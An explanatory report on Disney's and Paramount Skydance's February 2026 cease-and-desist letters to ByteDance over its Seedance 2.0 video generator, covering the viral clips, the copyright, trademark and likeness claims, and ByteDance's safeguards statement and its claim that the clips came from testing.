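# The Disney and Paramount Skydance cease-and-desist letters to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0

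## What is Seedance 2.0, and what set off the dispute?

Seedance 2.0 is an AI model that makes short videos with sound. The Chinese technology company ByteDance released it in China in February 2026. Within days, people were sharing clips of film stars fighting each other and of characters from Hollywood franchises in scenes no studio had shot. The US studios Disney and Paramount Skydance each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a private demand to stop conduct that the sender calls unlawful. Both objected to ByteDance's use of their films, series and characters, and Paramount also named Seedream, ByteDance's model for still images. The dispute eased in August, when ByteDance signed a copyright agreement covering both models with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the major US studios, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright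 pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

ByteDance, founded in 2012 and based in Beijing, is best known for the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Barmack (2026) says in *When Pitt Fought Cruise* that the company has more than 110,000 employees and reaches 150 markets. Since January 2026 it has held less than 20 percent of TikTok's US business, and a group of investors that includes Oracle and Silver Lake has held the rest. The studios wrote to ByteDance, whose research team, Seed, built Seedance 2.0, and their dispute did not involve those investors.

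### What a user supplies and what comes back

A user writes a prompt in ordinary language and may attach up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* gives a limit of twelve files in total, at least in the early test version. The model uses the files as material to imitate, and the user says in the prompt how to use each one. For example, a picture might become the opening frame while a video clip supplies the camera movement. For one launch demonstration, ByteDance used four images containing the shooting script, the character, the setting and the props, and asked for a 15-second film.

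The model generates video and sound together. Each output runs 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, according to the Seed team's technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), and can include several shots, dialogue, sound effects and music. Users can also upload an existing clip and ask the model to replace a character, change the plot or continue the scene. Although each output is short, anyone with an editing app can join several into a longer video.

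Reference inputs matter to the copyright dispute because a famous character can get into a clip in two ways. A user can supply the protected material by uploading a picture of Spider-Man, or can type the name and rely on what the model retained from training, the process in which a developer adjusts a model on a large collection of existing works. When the user only types the name, the protected material comes from the model, and the question becomes how ByteDance's model gained the ability to depict Spider-Man.

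The model also performed well, which partly explains the alarm. The Decoder warned that ByteDance had almost certainly picked its demonstration videos from a larger batch. Better evidence came from Arena, a website where people compare two clips without knowing which models made them and vote for the one they prefer. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video rankings. It scored 1450 for videos made from text, against 1371 for the runner-up, a version of Google's Veo 3.1. Arena still marked the Seedance scores as preliminary, and the text ranking was based on about 2,700 votes. ByteDance's own tests, which were not independent, also favoured Seedance. Its raters found the motion usable in about 98 percent of Seedance's text-to-video clips and 83 percent of those from Kling 3.0, a rival Chinese model.

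At first, ByteDance officially offered the model only to people in China, starting with a test version on Jimeng, its website for making images and video. The technical paper also lists Doubao, the company's chatbot, and Volcano Engine, its cloud service for developers. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, also found it in Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut, for users with a Douyin account. Developers elsewhere may have been able to reach it through third-party services.

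ByteDance blocked realistic human faces in uploaded material during the test on Jimeng, The Decoder reported. On its launch page, the company required identity verification or prior legal authorisation from anyone who wanted to use a real person's portrait as a reference. These rules applied to uploads and did not by themselves restrict users who typed an actor's name.

### The clips

The best-known clip came from Ruairi Robinson, an Irish filmmaker nominated for an Oscar for a short film. Just before the official launch, he posted on X a 15-second video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop in a ruined city. He wrote that it had taken "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2". Trabucchi's *The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble* describes an invented exchange between the actors about the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The video drew millions of views, according to Deseret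 News (2026). Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, responded on X: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us."

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, doubted that two lines of text had produced the clip. He found green-screen footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing what he identified as the same choreography, and he suspected that someone had fed that footage to the model along with pictures of the actors' faces. Kotaku repeated his argument and called the supposed leap in AI video "probably still snake oil", which goes further than his evidence. Peterson also argued that video generators handle shaky, handheld camera movement badly, but that is a weak argument against a model that later beat its rivals in blind votes. The matching choreography is harder to dismiss. The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video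 prompts warning* notes that Robinson later posted variants of the scene in which the dialogue, details of the characters and camera angles changed while the core of the fight stayed the same. This is what one would expect if all of them followed a single reference video, though it doesn't prove that they did. Whether a reference video was used matters for judging how far the technology had come, but it makes little difference to Cruise and Pitt, whose faces are in the clip either way.

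Other users made videos of established characters. Information Age lists Spider-Man, Nintendo's Mario, and Bryan Cranston as Walter White from the series *Breaking Bad*. *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026), by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reports that anime fans staged a fight between Luffy from *One Piece* and Goku from *Dragon Ball*. Users also generated Elijah Wood as Frodo from *The Lord of the Rings*.

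### Copyright, trademark and likeness

These clips raise different legal claims that belong to different people, though news reports often group them together as theft from Hollywood.

Copyright covers original works such as films, series and drawings, and in the United States it also covers characters that are distinctive enough. Only the owner may copy the work or authorise a new work based on it, called a derivative work. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the Seedance videos were perhaps too short to infringe a storyline, but that characters like Spider-Man and Mario are based on underlying artistic works. Studios have had some success with similar claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a US district court refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the operators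 of Hailuo, another Chinese video generator. The judge held that the studios had plausibly alleged that both the training and the generated videos infringed their characters. That is a low bar, since a judge at that stage takes the facts in the complaint as true.

A trademark is a sign, usually a name or a logo, that tells buyers whose product they are looking at. Trademark cases usually depend on whether people would be confused, for example into thinking that Disney had made or approved this video. A character's image can be both a trademark and protected by copyright, which is one reason people mix the two up. The headline of TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* uses the word "trademarked" for the characters, while the passages of Disney's letter in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) use "copyrighted". The difference matters because a prominent "AI-generated" label might clear up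 a viewer's confusion about who made a clip, but the clip could still contain an unlicensed copy of Darth Vader.

Likeness, a person's recognisable face or voice, is another separate matter. In the United States it is protected mainly by state law, through a "right of publicity" that belongs to the person. An actor who signs up for a film lets the studio use his face in that film and usually in its advertising, but owning the film does not give the studio ownership of his face.

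For this reason the most famous Seedance clip is not the core of the studios' complaint. Published descriptions of Robinson's video don't mention Cruise or Pitt playing an existing role. If he had made Cruise play Ethan Hunt, the spy in Paramount's *Mission: Impossible* series, Paramount would have had a character to defend. A studio might still suspect that the model learned Cruise's face from its films, but that would be a complaint about training, and the rooftop fight is poor evidence that the model was trained on any particular film. The examples Axios reports from Disney's letter are all characters: Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu from the *Star Wars* series and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. Even so, the Cruise–Pitt clip prompted the MPA's first public protest, which was about copyright, and this probably caused some of the confusion in the coverage.

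In other clips the claims overlap. The Elijah Wood video uses both a film character and Wood's face, so the owner of the film rights and Wood could each object on separate grounds, and a licence from one would not settle the other's objection.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of US screen actors and broadcasters, sided with the studios. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* quotes the union's statement, which objected to "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses". The union argued that this undercut people's ability to earn a living and disregarded "basic principles of consent". Like the studios, it called all of this "infringement", but its main objection was about consent, which an actor can withhold from a studio as well as from ByteDance. At the time, SAG-AFTRA was renegotiating its contract with the studios' bargaining body, and limits on the studios'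 own use of AI were among its priorities.

Weatherall granted that Disney might suffer commercial harm, but she worried more about the personal and emotional harm to real people whose likenesses these videos imitate, including private people with no union to support them. Neither Pitt nor Cruise, the two men in the clip, had commented publicly by 16 February, according to The New Daily (2026).

### What a cease-and-desist letter can do

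Anyone can send a cease-and-desist letter without a judge reviewing it, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. The letter cannot make ByteDance change its model, hand over documents or pay anything. ByteDance would have to agree to do so, or a court would have to order it.

A cease-and-desist letter weakens the recipient's position if a lawsuit follows, because the company will struggle to say it didn't know about the alleged infringement. Under the US Copyright Act, a court can award an owner up to $30,000 for each work infringed without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Carrying on after a letter full of specific examples is useful evidence of wilfulness. The letter also costs little, opens a negotiation and commits the sender to nothing, so a company that mainly wants the conduct to stop has good reason to send one before it sues.

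Disney has sometimes gotten AI companies to act with just a letter. After it wrote to the chatbot company Character.AI in September 2025, Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters, Axios reports. Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-made videos of Disney characters after Disney sent it a letter that December.

Suing a Chinese company is also slow. In February 2026 the copyright lawyer Aaron Moss, in remarks that appear in PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out*, pointed to the Hailuo case. Five months after filing, the studios were still trying to deliver the complaint under the Hague Convention, the treaty that governs the service of court papers abroad. Service in China can take up to two years. Moss also doubted whether US copyright law could apply to Seedance while ByteDance kept it out of the United States, where Hailuo was already available. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance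 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* went further and suggested that enforcement against a Chinese company might be nearly impossible. That looks too pessimistic, since the court in the Hailuo case later found that it had jurisdiction over the defendants. A cease-and-desist letter, however, does not have to be served under the treaty. Disney addressed its letter to John Rogovin, ByteDance's global general counsel, who had spent more than a decade as general counsel of Warner Bros. Entertainment.

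## What did Disney and Paramount accuse ByteDance of?

Disney and Paramount both accused ByteDance of using their works without permission, first to train its models and then to generate new material with their characters in it. Disney sent its letter on Friday, 13 February 2026, the day after Seedance 2.0's official launch, and Paramount sent its letter the next day. The table shows what the press has reported about each letter.

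| | Disney | Paramount Skydance |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 February 2026 | 14 February 2026 |
| Sender | David Singer, outside lawyer, of the firm Jenner & Block | Gabriel Miller, head of intellectual property |
| Addressee | John Rogovin, global general counsel | Liang Rubo, chief executive |
| Products | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance and Seedream |
| Works or characters named | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin and others | *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Dora the Explorer*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* |
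| Legal theories | Copyright | Copyright, trademark, unfair competition, "among other doctrines" |
| Demands | To stop; no detailed demands reported | Keep Paramount's content out of the models' training and outputs; remove infringing material |

The public knows both letters from excerpts that journalists chose. Axios obtained a copy of Disney's letter and broke the story. Reuters relied on a person familiar with the matter. That person's description, as reported in The Jerusalem Post, closely matches the passages in Axios. Variety obtained a copy of Paramount's letter, according to MediaNews4U's *Paramount Skydance issues cease-and-desist to ByteDance over alleged Seedance AI IP violations* (2026). TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* also draws on a copy. None of these outlets reproduced Disney's example videos or said how many there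 were. The letters may contain accusations that are missing from the table because no reporter quoted them.

Some outlets that repeated the excerpts attributed phrases to the wrong studio. "Blatant infringement" comes from Paramount's letter, but PetaPixel attributes it to Disney. The mistake is easy to make because SAG-AFTRA used the same phrase in a statement that TheWrap printed in its story about Disney's letter. Outlook India's *ByteDance Pledges Curbs On Seedance 2.0 After Paramount And Disney's Legal Threat* attributes "massive copyright infringement" to Disney and the MPA jointly. That phrase isn't in any of the passages Axios quotes from Disney's letter, and it looks like a garbled version of the MPA's complaint about unauthorised use "on a massive scale". In Disney's letter, Singer called ByteDance's conduct "willful, pervasive, and totally unacceptable".

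### Disney's letter

Singer accused ByteDance of pre-packaging Seedance "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters". Other outlets have described the alleged conduct quite differently. Ahmad (2026), in *ByteDance says it will add safeguards to AI video tool Seedance 2.0*, took it to mean that ByteDance had trained the model on the library. Outlook India wrote that ByteDance had given Seedance access to it. According to Resonate's *Stealing Isn’t Innovation* (2026), Disney accused Seedance of hosting the library; according to MediaNews4U, Disney accused ByteDance's platforms of distributing it.

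If ByteDance trained a model on pirated films, it copied them on its own computers before the launch, and users never saw them. If it hosted or distributed a library, users could open it and choose from it, as on a pirate streaming site. Seedance doesn't work that way. Users typed a character's name or uploaded a picture, and no published account describes a menu of characters such as Darth Vader.

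Singer most likely meant that the product came with the ability to produce Disney's characters. He described a library of characters, not of films, and said ByteDance had packaged it into the service. Warner Bros. made the same point more bluntly a few days later. According to The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters*, the studio said its characters were already in the service when users arrived, and it blamed ByteDance for that, not the users.

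Read this way, the charge presupposes training, which is how a model would acquire such an ability. It gives little indication of where ByteDance got the films. "Pirated" could mean that the company downloaded them from pirate sites, or only that it had no licence, and the published passages don't make clear which.

Singer added that ByteDance was treating Disney's property like "free public domain clip art". Clip art means the ready-made drawings that software companies used to bundle with word processors. Works in the public domain have no copyright protection, often because it has expired, so anyone may use them. Disney's examples are far from entering the public domain. Spider-Man, the oldest of the four characters Axios names, first appeared in a comic book in 1962, and the US copyright in that comic runs until the end of 2057.

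With the clip art comparison, Singer also blamed ByteDance, and only indirectly the people who typed the prompts. Someone making a birthday card chooses the drawing, but the software company supplies it, just as Singer accused ByteDance of supplying the characters.

The main legal claim in the published excerpts is Singer's allegation that ByteDance was "hijacking" the characters by "reproducing, distributing, and creating derivative works featuring those characters". The US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do each of these things. Reproducing could include both copying a film into ByteDance's training data and generating an image of Darth Vader with Seedance. Distributing means passing copies to the public, and Disney could argue that ByteDance does this when it delivers clips to users. A new scene with Grogu would be a derivative work.

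In the published passages, Singer accused ByteDance itself of doing all of this. He did not argue there that users infringed Disney's copyright and that ByteDance was responsible for helping them, which lawyers call secondary liability. He may have done so elsewhere in the letter. In court, Disney would have to defend the direct accusation against the obvious reply that a user asked for the clip.

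The word "willful" lays the groundwork for claiming the higher damages that US law allows when a company knows it is infringing or recklessly disregards the risk. In Axios's excerpts, the only support for this charge is the statement that ByteDance had acted "Over Disney's well-publicized objections". Disney had by then sued two AI companies and written to several others, and ByteDance's lawyers almost certainly knew about this.

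Those objections were about other companies' products, and Axios mentions no earlier complaint from Disney to ByteDance. Singer wrote that Seedance had been available for only a few days, presumably including the test version before the official launch. The published evidence shows that ByteDance had good reason to expect Disney's reaction, but not that it received a warning about Seedance and ignored it.

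To show that the infringement was also "pervasive", Disney included many example videos. The four characters that Axios names come from Marvel's comics, the original *Star Wars* films, the streaming series *The Mandalorian*, and *Family Guy*, which Disney acquired when it bought much of 21st Century Fox in 2019. This range supports the charge better than four examples of the same character would.

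Spider-Man is the most complicated example because Disney owns the comic-book character through Marvel, while Sony Pictures holds the film rights and has released his solo live-action films. A clip that imitates the costume from one of those films might therefore copy from both companies. Sony sent ByteDance its own letter in the following days, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

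To show how far the infringement had spread, Disney also pointed to such videos that users had posted publicly on social media. The posts are good evidence of that spread because they are dated and anyone can view them, but they are weaker evidence of what ByteDance did. Viewers see the finished clip without the prompt or uploads behind it, so they can't tell whether Spider-Man came from the model or from a picture the user supplied. The posts also show users sharing the clips, often on sites ByteDance doesn't own, whereas Singer accused ByteDance of distributing them.

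Singer wrote that Disney believed these examples were "just the tip of the iceberg". The clips were spreading quickly, so he may have been right, but Axios reports no count or estimate to support the claim.

Disney also alleged that ByteDance was using Disney characters to benefit a commercial service. A copy can infringe copyright even if nobody earns anything from it, but a commercial purpose can count against fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

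### Paramount's letter

Miller wrote to ByteDance's chief executive instead of its legal department, and he complained about more of the company's products. He called the tools in dispute the "Seed Platforms", and TheWrap identifies them as Seedance and Seedream.

Including Seedream extends the complaint from videos to still images. It also matters for the videos, because a user can make a picture of a character in an image generator and upload it to Seedance as a reference input. If ByteDance stopped people from typing "SpongeBob" into the video generator but still let them make pictures of him in its image generator, they could easily get around the block.

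Paramount also complained of infringement that began before Seedance 2.0, so withdrawing that model alone would not have met its complaint. According to Resonate, Miller wrote that with the release of Seedance 2.0 the infringement appeared "not only to be continuing but becoming more prevalent". He was presumably objecting to older versions of the tools as well, though no published passage names them.

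His broadest factual claim was that "much of the content" from the Seed Platforms contains "vivid depictions" of Paramount's franchises and characters. If he meant that a large share of what people make with Seedance and Seedream features Paramount's characters, the claim is doubtful, because ByteDance offers these tools for general use and the published passages include no sample or count. Paramount needed to claim only that the tools readily produce its characters when someone asks for them.

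Most of the seven franchises are mainly cartoons. One is *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an animated series from Paramount's children's channel Nickelodeon. It is unrelated to James Cameron's *Avatar* films, which belong to Disney. Cartoon characters are fairly easy to compare with Seedance's output. SpongeBob, for example, has a fixed shape, colour and outfit, so anyone can put a Seedance frame beside one from the series and see how much they share.

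*The Godfather* is a harder case because Vito Corleone, the head of the family in the first film, looks like Marlon Brando, who played him. A clip of Corleone may therefore reproduce both the character and the actor's face, as the clip of Elijah Wood as Frodo does.

*Mission: Impossible* is not on the reported list, although TheWrap's *ByteDance to Implement AI Safeguards After Seedance 2.0 Pushback From Disney, Paramount* mentions it among the films that users imitated. Its absence is a little surprising because much of the uproar was about Tom Cruise.

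Miller described the outputs as "often indistinguishable, both visually and audibly" from Paramount's own works. Such a close resemblance would help Paramount under copyright law because it is evidence of copying, and under trademark law because viewers might mistake a clip for a real episode. "Audibly" must refer to Seedance, since Seedream makes only still images, and presumably covers the characters' voices and perhaps their music.

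"Indistinguishable" is Paramount's own judgement, as there is no mention in the published excerpts of a test of whether people could tell the clips from the originals. MediaNews4U reports that the comparison covered stories as well as characters. Paramount's claim is stronger for the characters than for the stories, because the clips are so short.

Miller relied on copyright, trademark and unfair competition, "among other doctrines", a phrase that left him room to add claims later. Unfair competition is a looser body of law against misleading or dishonest business conduct, such as passing off one company's goods as another's. The passages quoted from Disney's letter are based only on copyright.

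Miller wrote that the platforms had "repeatedly infringed" all seven franchises by producing the images and videos, performing them publicly and distributing them, according to Outlook India. The quoted parts of Disney's letter do not mention public performance. In US copyright law, public performance includes streaming a video to the public, so Paramount's accusation also covers clips that people watch on ByteDance's services without downloading them. The term is a poor fit for Seedream's still images, because the law treats showing a still picture as display, which is a separate right.

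### Training and outputs

In the published excerpts, Paramount makes the accusation about training more explicitly than Disney does. TheWrap quotes Miller as writing that it is "self-evident that our company's intellectual property was used to train the models". He added that ByteDance had done this "without our consent" and that it was "a violation of the law".

These claims need different kinds of support. Paramount is in a good position to know whether it gave consent. Its claim that the training broke the law is a legal conclusion, which ByteDance could contest even if it admitted using Paramount's works. The term "self-evident" suggests that Miller inferred ByteDance's use of those works from what the models produce. The published passages cite no training records or witness from inside ByteDance. The inference is plausible, but a court would want more evidence if ByteDance denied it.

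Disney's accusation about training is less clear. Axios reports that Disney accused ByteDance of infringing its works to train and develop the model without paying, and the source who spoke to Reuters gave a similar account. None of the sentences Axios quotes contains the word "train". The closest is the sentence about the pirated library, which may be why outlets without a copy of the letter understood it so differently. Axios's summary is probably accurate, since its reporter had the letter. But the published reports don't show how strong Disney's claim is or what evidence, if any, Singer offered for it.

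On outputs, by contrast, Disney's letter included specific videos of specific characters, while press accounts of Paramount's letter list franchises and describe the results in general terms. The European Commission IP Helpdesk presents Disney's letter only as a challenge to videos with recognisable elements from *Star Wars* and Marvel, which is accurate but omits the training claim.

Evidence for one of the two accusations may not support the other. Suppose a user uploads a picture of Dora and asks Seedance to make her dance. The resulting video may infringe Paramount's copyright, but it doesn't show that ByteDance trained the model on *Dora the Explorer*. If ByteDance did train on the series and then blocked every request for Dora, Paramount could still object to the training, even with no new videos of her to object to.

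Miller told ByteDance to make sure that Paramount's content "is not used or created" by the company or its Seed Platforms in future. "Used" would cover training and "created" would cover outputs, so filtering prompts could satisfy only part of the demand. Singer must have asked ByteDance to stop as well, since that is the purpose of a cease-and-desist letter, but the accounts of Disney's letter don't mention any specific steps. No outlet reports that either studio set a deadline, asked for money or requested ByteDance's training records.

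Miller's other demand was that ByteDance "remove all infringing instances of Paramount's content from ByteDance's platforms and systems". TheWrap interprets this as a demand to take down infringing results. ByteDance could do that by deleting clips from its own services, but it could not delete the copies that users had posted on X. "Systems" could also include the stored training data and the models themselves, which would make the demand far more expensive to meet. ByteDance could delete its copies of *SpongeBob SquarePants* from its servers, but a trained model has no separate SpongeBob file to delete. To remove him from the model, the company would probably have to retrain it without Paramount's works or find a way to undo their effect on it.

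## What did ByteDance answer, and did the clips come from testing?

ByteDance publicly answered the two letters with a short press statement. The company said that it respected intellectual property rights, had heard the concerns about Seedance 2.0, and was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" as it worked to prevent "the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users". At least one outlet also quotes ByteDance as saying that the clips came from testing before the launch. That claim is much less well sourced than the statement, and whether it is true depends on what counts as the launch.

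### The statement of 15 and 16 February

Ortutay (2026), of the Associated Press, reports that ByteDance issued the statement on Sunday 15 February, the day after Paramount's letter. The French news agency AFP also received it that Sunday, according to eNCA's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*. Reuters dated it to Monday in a story carried by RTÉ as *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*. The BBC also received the statement, according to Screen Daily. The wording is the same wherever these outlets quote it, so the two dates probably just reflect when each newsroom received the text.

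In the quoted text, ByteDance did not mention Disney or Paramount, and it neither admitted nor denied infringing their copyright. It also did not name any new safeguards or say when it would introduce them. Reuters noted at the time that the company had not elaborated on its measures, and the European Commission IP Helpdesk made the same point in March.

The statement's biggest omission was how ByteDance trained the model, which both studios had complained about. When Information Age asked whether ByteDance had used copyrighted works for training, a spokesperson sent the magazine the statement and did not answer the question. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, which appeared after Seedance 2.0 had reached the video editor CapCut, still lists the training data as undisclosed. This silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that has just received two legal threats has good reason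 not to discuss its training data, whatever the data contains.

ByteDance's promise to strengthen "current" safeguards implied that it already had some. Three days earlier, MPA head Charles Rivkin had said the service operated "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the safeguards journalists had described by then dealt with real people's faces, while Rivkin was talking about copyright.

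ByteDance promised to take steps, and described preventing unauthorised use as something it was still working on. Some headlines made the promise sound firmer. RTÉ, for example, wrote in its headline that ByteDance had pledged to prevent such use.

The last two words, "by users", attribute the misuse to ByteDance's customers, whom the company says it is trying to stop. Disney's lawyer had accused ByteDance itself of copying the characters, and Paramount's had accused ByteDance's platforms. The opening line of the Reuters story refers only to unauthorised use "on" the video generator, which leaves open who was responsible.

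ByteDance has a point about outputs, since users choose to ask for Darth Vader. But users had no say in which works ByteDance trained the model on, so the company could keep its promise in full without addressing the studios' complaint about training.

The promise also covered "likeness", which does not appear in the published passages of either studio's letter. Likeness was the main concern of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, so ByteDance was probably answering all its critics with one statement.

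The MPA was not satisfied. It wrote in its own letter to ByteDance, which Axios reported on 20 February, that it needed "far more than general statements" and that its review of social media "continues to reveal examples of Seedance producing material that clearly infringes" its members' rights.

### The claim about testing

The claim about testing appears in *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynetnews, which quotes ByteDance as saying, "The content that appeared was created during pre-launch testing phases". The article doesn't name the outlet that first received this remark or say when ByteDance made it. Ynetnews is the English edition of a Hebrew site, so the wording may also be a translation.

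The claim about testing does not appear in Reuters' story of 16 February, in the versions published by RTÉ and ARY News (*ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*, 2026), or in AFP's report. It is unclear where the claim was first published, and it lacks a date, a named spokesperson and a known recipient. It is therefore less well supported than the statement about safeguards, which several newsrooms independently confirm.

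ByteDance's answer is also vague. "The content that appeared" could mean the Cruise–Pitt fight, the examples in Disney's letter or every Seedance clip online, and "launch" could mean the release in China or a later one worldwide. ByteDance also didn't say who created the content.

Ynetnews judged the claim correct, reasoning that although ByteDance had officially launched the model on 6 February, it was still testing it within China and had not released it worldwide. The claim holds only if "launch" means the worldwide release, because almost all the famous clips came after 6 February.

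### When did Seedance 2.0 launch?

Other sources give a later date. According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, a trial version entered open testing on the Jimeng website on Saturday 7 February. The official launch followed on Thursday 12 February. ByteDance's announcement, titled "Seedance 2.0 Official Launch", has the same date but begins "We recently launched", as if the launch had already happened.

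The company's technical paper, *Seedance 2.0*, gives the official release in China as "early February", which fits the 7th better than the 12th, though "early" is a loose term. The paper also gives the model's identifier for developers, which ends in 260128. If those digits are a date, as they appear to be, ByteDance had finalised this version by 28 January.

The simplest explanation is that ByteDance opened the model to the public around 7 February and formally announced it on the 12th. Ynetnews may have its date slightly wrong, or some users may have had access a day early. The table uses these dates and includes the best-known early clips.

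| Date in February 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 (6 according to Ynetnews) | Open testing begins on Jimeng |
| 9 | Jimeng bars realistic images of people as reference inputs; AFP reports that Seedance clips are flooding social networks worldwide |
| 10 | A clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti appears on X |
| 11 | Ruairi Robinson posts the Cruise–Pitt fight on X |
| 12 | ByteDance announces the official launch; the MPA protests |
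| 13 | Disney sends its letter |
| 14 | Paramount sends its letter |
| 15–16 | ByteDance issues its statement on safeguards |

ByteDance's critics mostly treated 12 February as the model's release date. Rivkin said that day that Seedance had used US works on a massive scale "in a single day". In a letter to ByteDance, the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch claimed that users had made the Cruise–Pitt fight within 24 hours of the model "going live on February 12th" (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*). They also mentioned a rewritten ending of the series *Stranger Things* and a battle on Mars between the comic-book characters Thanos and Superman.

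The date of Robinson's post contradicts the senators. Time zones might explain part of the gap, since Beijing is eight hours ahead of London and a post made in London on the evening of the 11th would fall on the 12th in China, but they can't explain clips from the 9th and 10th. The error also helps ByteDance, because if the launch was on 12 February, the company can truthfully reply that the most famous example is older than the product.

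### Who the testers were

Seedance's pre-launch testers included members of the public. Sixth Tone calls the trial "open testing", and the people using Seedance filled Chinese social media with clips.

TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, instead describes the model as being in "internal testing". The phrase may be a literal translation of *neice*, a term Chinese companies use for trial versions that they also offer to selected outsiders. TechNode's article is about an outsider who had used the model. According to Villpress, ByteDance acknowledged that the model had attracted more attention than it expected during "beta testing".

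The trial was officially open only in mainland China, but foreigners found ways to use it. Jiemian's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* reports that people shared guides to downloading the Chinese apps and getting around the restrictions. Each video used up credits, which Jimeng initially limited, and foreign demand created a secondary market. On 11 February, one X user attributed a Seedance clip to ChatCut, an app that isn't ByteDance's. If that attribution is accurate, people could use the model through another company's product before the official launch.

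No source gives the number of testers, but their clips reached a large audience. AFP's report in SpaceDaily on 9 February said the model was in "a limited test mode in China" but that its footage was already flooding social networks worldwide. By 12 February, posts on the subject had drawn more than 70 million views on the Chinese platform Weibo, according to Sixth Tone.

### The early ban on real faces

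The clearest evidence of how ByteDance handled problems during the test is the case of Pan Tianhong, a popular Chinese video maker known as Tim, who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm. On Monday 9 February he posted a video showing what Seedance had done with a single photograph of him. It had recreated his office, shown him from behind, and given him a voice almost identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording. He called the results "terrifying".

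The operators of Jimeng responded the same day. In a notice quoted by TechNode, they said they were making "urgent changes based on user feedback". Users could no longer upload realistic photos or videos of people as reference subjects. Jimeng and the chatbot Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. Villpress describes the suspension as temporary, and three days later the rules on ByteDance's launch page allowed real portraits under certain conditions.

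The ban covered only uploads, so Ynetnews overstates it by describing an update that prevented the use of real people's likenesses. Robinson posted his clip two days after the ban. If he used only a two-line prompt, as he wrote, the ban would not have affected him. If someone supplied photos of Cruise and Pitt, as Aron Peterson suspected, they must have done so before the ban, found a way around it or used a service where it didn't apply.

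The episode shows that ByteDance could change the tool within a day. It also had reason to look at famous characters. Sixth Tone mentions early clips of cats fighting Godzilla, and Jiemian found users pitting Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, against Disney's Marvel superheroes. None of the accounts of that week describes a similar ban on characters.

A filter for characters would have been harder to build than one for faces. Software can enforce the rule on faces just by recognising that an upload shows a realistic person, but to block characters it has to identify each one in many drawing styles and catch users who describe Spider-Man without naming him. That could explain a delay, but ByteDance did not offer this explanation in its statement.

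### How far the claim holds

If "launch" means the announcement of 12 February, ByteDance is right about the most famous clip and about others that alarmed people that week. It is probably also right about some of the videos in Disney's letter, because Disney sent the letter only a day after the announcement and would have needed time to collect them. The published accounts don't date those videos, so this can't be checked.

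The testing claim can't account for every clip, because people could still make clips after 12 February. The MPA was still finding examples on 20 February, though some may have been older clips it had only just noticed. ByteDance is in the best position to settle the matter. It could probably trace many of the clips made on its own services to an account and a creation time, but its reported remarks include no such evidence.

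The claim is misleading if it suggests that the clips leaked from a closed trial, because ByteDance had opened the trial to the public, and members of the public made the clips. Disney's lawyer, David Singer, evidently counted the trial as a release too, since he wrote the day after the official launch that Seedance "has only been available for a few days" (quoted in Currier, 2026).

A more generous reading is that ByteDance meant the worldwide launch. AFP's report, which SpaceDaily's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) dates to 16 February, still describes the model as a limited test version in China, and ByteDance had reportedly said that it planned to bring the model to CapCut users around the world. On this reading, every clip up to that point was made before the launch, including any made with the product ByteDance had already announced as officially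 launched in China. The claim would then be true, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the clips were made.

### What testing would excuse

Even if every disputed clip came from the test, that would excuse little. US copyright law has no general exception for products in testing, and an owner doesn't have to prove that the copier meant to infringe. Testing could still affect the damages, because a company that finds a fault during a test and quickly fixes it looks less wilful than one that doesn't. A small test might also do less harm, but that is hard to argue when millions of people have watched the results.

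ByteDance had to train the model before anyone could test it, so attributing the clips to testing doesn't address the complaint about training. If testers could type "Spider-Man" and get a recognisable Spider-Man, the model could already generate the character before the launch.

The claim that the clips came from testing also makes it less convincing to blame them on users, as the phrase "by users" does. Both can be true, since the testers were users. But if the clips appeared because the product was unfinished, ByteDance was responsible for finishing it, and it had invited those people to try it.

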